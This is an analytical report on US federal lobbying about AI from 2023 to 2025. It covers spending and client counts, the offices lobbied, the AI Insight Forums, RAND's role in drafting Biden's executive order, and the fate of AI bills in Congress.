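The organizations that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on federal lobbying across all issues that year, according to OpenSecrets figures that Public Citizen cites. The figure includes, for example, what the US Chamber of Commerce spent lobbying on railway safety and credit card fees.

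The $957 million total is so large mainly because big lobbying organizations tend to lobby on almost everything. Public Citizen found that 15 of the 20 largest spenders on federal lobbying had lobbied on AI. Henshall reports that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million in 2023, while the Mozilla Foundation spent $120,000 and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $80,000. A single mention of AI by a company the size of Amazon therefore adds more to the total than a hundred organizations the size of the Action Fund would.

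Nobody can calculate how much lobbying spending went to AI, but figures from Bloomberg Government give some idea of the scale. Outside lobbying firms earned nearly $300 million from AI-related work from 2023 through 2025, including almost $130 million in 2025. That leaves about $170 million for 2023 and 2024. If this income grew between those two years, the firms earned less than $85 million in 2023.

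Even that figure is probably too high for the outside firms, because Bloomberg Government counted the full fee from any report that matched its keywords, whatever else the firm worked on for the client. But it left out spending on companies' in-house lobbyists, which is a large part of the $957 million. So the comparison cannot give a figure for all AI lobbying in 2023, but $957 million is clearly the wrong number to use.

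Spending by companies that only develop AI is a clearer measure of AI lobbying, because nearly all of their lobbying is likely to concern AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere spent a combined $610,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $2.71 million in 2024, according to TechCrunch.

### Counts for later years

OpenSecrets counted 648 organizations in 2024, up 41 percent from its revised figure of 458 for 2023. TechCrunch reported the increase as 141 percent, but that is the 2024 count as a percentage of the 2023 count. ABC News gave a figure of 462 for 2024, which must cover only the early part of the year, since TechCrunch gives 556 for the first six months. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that growth had stopped.

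The available counts for 2025 use different methods and seem to disagree. PYMNTS reported that the Financial Times' analysis found about the same number of organizations in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier. Tanglis and O'Grady found that the number of clients more than tripled, from just over 300 in 2022 to more than 1,000 in 2025.

These findings are compatible. Most of the growth that Tanglis and O'Grady measured, at least in the number of lobbyists, came before 2025. The number of lobbyists working on AI issues rose by 66 percent in 2023, 40 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025, when it reached 3,570. That was 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. A full-year total is also higher than a half-year total because it includes organizations that first mention AI after June.

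The 2025 figure of more than 1,000 clients should not go on the same graph as OpenSecrets' 451, or even Public Citizen's 566. Tanglis and O'Grady changed the earlier method in several ways:

- They added data centers to the search. The number of lobbyists who mentioned data centers rose from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025, so this adds more in later years than in earlier ones. But 90 percent of the AI issue lobbyists in 2025 matched on AI or a variation of the term.
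- They merged some subsidiaries with their parent companies, such as Waymo with Google. This lowers the number of clients.
- They used a different industry classification, which puts Meta and Google under media and entertainment. Their figure of 30 percent for software and services appears to be a share of corporate clients' lobbyists only, so it does not show that the technology share rose from the 20 percent of 2023.

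The figures for 2022 and 2025 use the same method. Between those years, the number of client–lobbyist relationships rose by 265 percent, from 1,672 to 6,110, while the number of lobbyists rose by 168 percent. Relationships grew faster because the average number of clients each lobbyist represented on AI issues rose from about 1.3 to 1.7.

Income is the least comparable series. Outside firms reported a record $37.2 million from AI-related lobbying in the last quarter of 2025, 38 percent more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government. Bloomberg Government's keywords include "robotics", "big data", "internet of things" and "smart glasses", so its figure covers a much broader subject than the one OpenSecrets searched for. The figure also excludes fees for advice that firms give without registering as lobbyists. For example, Forbes Tate Partners, one of the top 20 firms by AI-related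 lobbying income, advises the defense company TurbineOne on AI messaging but is not registered to lobby for it.

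## Whom the lobbyists approached and what they changed

### Congress, the White House and the agencies

Almost everyone who lobbied on AI in 2023 lobbied Congress, and about a third lobbied the White House. Public Citizen ranked federal offices by how many of the year's 3,410 client–lobbyist relationships involved lobbying them:

| Office | Relationships in 2023 | Share of all relationships |
|---|---|---|
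| Senate | 3,314 | 97% |
| House of Representatives | 3,283 | 96% |
| White House | 1,117 | 33% |
| Commerce | 574 | 17% |
| Health and Human Services | 364 | 11% |
| Homeland Security | 364 | 11% |
| Treasury | 362 | 11% |
| Transportation | 349 | 10% |
| Defense | 342 | 10% |
| Federal Trade Commission | 298 | 9% |
| State | 240 | 7% |
| Energy | 226 | 7% |

Eight more departments and agencies had between 103 and 189 each, including Labor, Justice and the Federal Reserve.

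Public Citizen counted each agency under its parent department, so lobbying of NIST appears under Commerce. OMB is not listed separately and is probably included in the White House figure.

The ranking likely exaggerates the White House's lead over the agencies. Everyone at the White House is a covered official, but most agency staff are not, so a lobbyist can often talk to an agency without having to report it. Transportation ranks where it does partly because Public Citizen searched for the word "autonomous".

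### Whether the executive order caused the rise

The number of relationships that involved lobbying the White House rose in every quarter of 2023, from 323 in the first to 931 in the fourth, an increase of 188 percent. Public Citizen's *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations*, the press release for the same report, gives 921 for the fourth quarter. This is probably a typing error, because the release also gives the increase as 188 percent, and 921 would make it 185 percent.

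Public Citizen says that Biden's executive order led to more lobbying of the White House and other agencies. Its evidence is mainly the timing, which is weak support because AI lobbying had been growing all year. OpenSecrets counted 129 organizations lobbying on AI in the first quarter, 235 in the second and 323 in the third (the match with the White House figure is a coincidence). That was a 150 percent increase before Biden signed the order.

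Lobbying reports do not date contacts, so they don't show whether a filer lobbied on the draft of Biden's AI executive order or on the final text, which he signed on October 30. The reports also list the offices contacted for each general issue area, not for each topic within it. A filer that listed both AI and privacy under the computer industry may have talked to the White House only about privacy.

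The order could have increased lobbying before it was issued. Public Citizen's footnotes cite Politico stories from June and mid-October about the White House's preparations, so lobbyists had months to try to shape it. That could explain the steady rise in lobbying, but so could the popularity of ChatGPT and the growing number of AI bills.

OpenSecrets counted just over 350 organizations in the first nine months of 2023 and 451 for the full year, so up to 100 mentioned AI for the first time that year in their fourth-quarter reports. Some were probably responding to the order, with its deadlines and draft rules, and others to the Senate forums. The order probably increased lobbying in November and December, but the 188 percent figure does not measure its effect. A better test would compare agencies that received assignments under the order with agencies that did not, before and after October.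 Public Citizen charts ten offices by quarter but does not make that comparison.

### Public support for regulation, private resistance

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called for regulation at hearings and forums, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a federal licensing system and a new agency. But Henshall reports that companies tended to favor permissive or voluntary rules in private. One congressional staffer said that technology companies resist any mandatory requirement.

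This account rests on few sources. Henshall interviewed two congressional staffers, two nonprofit advocates and two named experts, one of whom, Hamza Chaudhry, works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. Henshall does not identify a company that said one thing in public and another in a particular meeting, and the article includes no reply from any company. It is decent evidence of a general pattern but provides little evidence about OpenAI or Microsoft specifically. A company can also sincerely want a licensing law but oppose how a particular bill would set up licensing.

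Some opposition to AI regulation was public. In December 2023, Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the firm would support any political candidate who opposed regulation that would stifle innovation.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, also uses interviews to study regulatory capture, which happens when an industry bends regulation toward its own interests and away from the public's. The researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics and think tank researchers, four of them European. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

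Wei and colleagues also say that many companies are less supportive of regulation in private, but they cite press reports, apparently including Henshall's, so their claim is not independent confirmation. Their congressional staffer added that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. If so, a company could support regulation under its own name while helping to fund an association that opposed it.

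### Lobbyists as a source of expertise

Divyansh Kaushik, the other named expert in Henshall's article, viewed the lobbying more favorably, saying that most companies try to strengthen national security or the economy when they talk to Congress, though "the bottom line is important."

Congress also needed technical help. In the Associated Press story on ABC News, Craig Albright, the top lobbyist for the Software Alliance, called educating lawmakers "the primary thing that we do." The alliance's members include Microsoft and OpenAI. Universities had trouble competing, partly because they lacked the computing power to study the most advanced AI systems. Max Tegmark, a researcher at MIT, compared the experience to trying to explain something in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

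Teaching members of Congress can be an effective way to lobby them. Varun Krovi, who lobbied for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told the Associated Press that it builds trust because the lobbyist is not asking a member to support or oppose a bill. Both industry and Krovi's group, which wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, used this approach. A briefing that concerns no particular bill, rule or program may also fall outside the LDA's definition of a lobbying contact.

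The expertise lobbyists offer is hard to separate from their attempts to influence policy. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing at which experts from a cryptocurrency exchange gave "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. The staffer also said that companies prefer to argue over technical details because they know far more about them than officials do. Lobbyists also argued for policy positions. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who works on AI, said their constant theme was "don't do what the EU has done."

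Industry also supplied most of the expertise at some public hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) covers six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and argues that their stories about AI made stricter regulation seem impractical or even un-American. Leach analyzed what people said, so the study cannot establish that the testimony changed what any senator did.

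### Access to the forums

The AI Insight Forums gave executives access to senators that does not appear in lobbying reports. The loudest complaints were about the first forum, in September, whose guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. The four host senators asked the questions, and other senators could not speak, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023). The other senators could only submit questions in writing. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said in NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit* that the executives wanted to "lobby Congress behind closed doors with no questions asked." Josh Hawley, a Republican who boycotted the event, told Raw Story that the arrangement was "ridiculous."

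Schumer replied that there was "a balanced and diverse group at the table," according to Tech Newsday. VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door* reported that he had wanted experts to talk to each other and look for consensus while senators listened. In the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, co-host Todd Young challenged the critics to name who was missing, and Mike Rounds pointed out that the guests competed and disagreed with one another. The guests also included the president of the AFL-CIO and Deb Raji, an expert on auditing algorithms.

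The guest lists for the later forums support both sides to some extent. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, counted 127 attendees at the first seven forums, 13 of them from unions. Academics and civil society groups also attended. The last forum, on national security, was much less balanced. Its 21 guests included two from civil society groups and one from a union, alongside executives from military and technology companies such as Palantir, Anduril, Scale AI and Microsoft. Most industry guests asked for more government funding for AI, according to people Miller spoke with. The union president, Matthew Biggs, objected to spending billions of taxpayer dollars without strict oversight.

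At the eighth forum, on catastrophic risks, Schumer asked each guest to estimate the probability of disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. The guests also discussed whether companies like OpenAI wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Attendees said the group quickly rejected this theory, but the group included staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.

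Personal connections may also have helped companies get invited. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees noted that Microsoft, which had hired Schumer's former top aide, was the only company with two representatives at the first forum. But Microsoft was also one of the largest companies in AI, and no published evidence links the aide to the invitations.

### Comments to agencies

Companies could also influence the agencies carrying out the order by sending written comments, which do not count as lobbying contacts. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to find out whether companies used their technical knowledge to dominate the evidence that regulators see.

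They found little sign of this in the comments. In comments of the same length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and universities 2.4 times as many. Trade associations also cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so businesses may be leaving the legal arguments to their associations.

But a citation count is a poor measure of influence, because a company can persuade an agency with facts about its own models without citing anything. Tran and colleagues also left out attachments shorter than two pages and any proposal that had not led to a government response. The earlier research they review is mixed. Yackee and colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Love found that in 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, about two-thirds of agencies' references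 to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### RAND and the executive order

The best-documented case of outside influence on the order involves the RAND Corporation, a think tank. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the order, including its reporting and security requirements. Best of AI's summary of that story, *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, names RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and senior information scientist Jeff Alstott among those involved.

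RAND did not deny helping with the executive order. Senator Ted Cruz wrote in a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024) that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed it. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported "substantial" written drafts. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said RAND's role is to do research and share it with policymakers.

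Critics thought RAND had gone beyond technical help. An AI researcher told Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation" because it was the first to recommend key provisions, instead of helping the administration write up its own priorities (quoted in Liberty Nation). Critics also pointed to RAND's funding from Open Philanthropy, which gave it more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

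Cruz argued that the order protected established AI companies and that it adopted all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. That overlap suggests that RAND's ideas mattered, though the White House may already have agreed with them. Cruz opposed the order, and the letter wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the AI companies' "charitable arm". Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

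Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). But the article cautions that such ties do not prove donors dictate what a think tank says, because donors often support people who already agree with them. Matheny had also worked in the Biden White House until June 2022 and had connections there that did not depend on RAND's donors.

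It is unclear whether the reporting requirements helped Anthropic and OpenAI. The requirements imposed new duties on the largest developers, and the high computing threshold exempted most smaller competitors.

If the White House asked RAND for specific information, RAND's written answers would be exempt from the LDA, so this kind of influence can easily be missing from the filings. Wei and colleagues' study does not cover it either, because they looked only at harmful influence by companies. Their study came from a RAND center that Alstott had directed in September 2023, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for it.

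### What happened to the bills

All five AI bills that recur in the filings expired without becoming law when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. OpenSecrets reports that members introduced at least 48 AI bills in 2023 and that neither chamber had voted on any of them by early January 2024.

Tanglis and O'Grady write that Congress had still not regulated AI "in any meaningful way" by early 2026, and they blame the surge in lobbying. Lawmakers and lobbyists told the Associated Press in 2024 that the lack of legislation showed that the industry's campaign had worked, though lobbyists have a reason to take credit. Congress also seems out of step with the public. In a Gallup poll cited in Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), 97 percent of Americans supported regulating AI, but people who support regulation in general may disagree about any particular bill.

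Bills with industry support also failed, which is the main reason to doubt that lobbyists were to blame for the failure of others. One was the CREATE AI Act, which Anthropic and several universities lobbied for, according to OpenSecrets. Most bills die in any Congress, with or without organized opposition.

Still, blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. A company that wants to stop a bill may need to persuade only a committee chair, while its supporters need both chambers and usually the president. So the industry could have been able to stop regulation even if it could not pass the bills it liked. Good evidence would be a sponsor who dropped a provision after meeting with lobbyists, or a committee that canceled a vote. The filings cannot show this, and neither Henshall nor the Associated Press describes such a case.

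Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study did not think the industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about its influence. They were mainly concerned that capture could lead to weak regulation or none, and only three of the 17 interviews covered the use of regulation to hurt competitors. The experts mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems and solutions officials consider) in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13.

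These numbers are a rough guide to what concerned policy experts at the time. The researchers did not choose the interviewees at random. They also showed each one a table of possible channels of influence before asking which mattered most, and this may have affected the answers. Capture is also hard to identify when people disagree about what regulation should achieve, and the interviewees named 14 different goals.

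Later events suggest that heavy spending does not guarantee results. Large technology and AI companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, Quartz reports, citing the nonpartisan group Issue One. That year Congress twice failed to pass a ban on state AI rules, which would have freed AI companies from many requirements.
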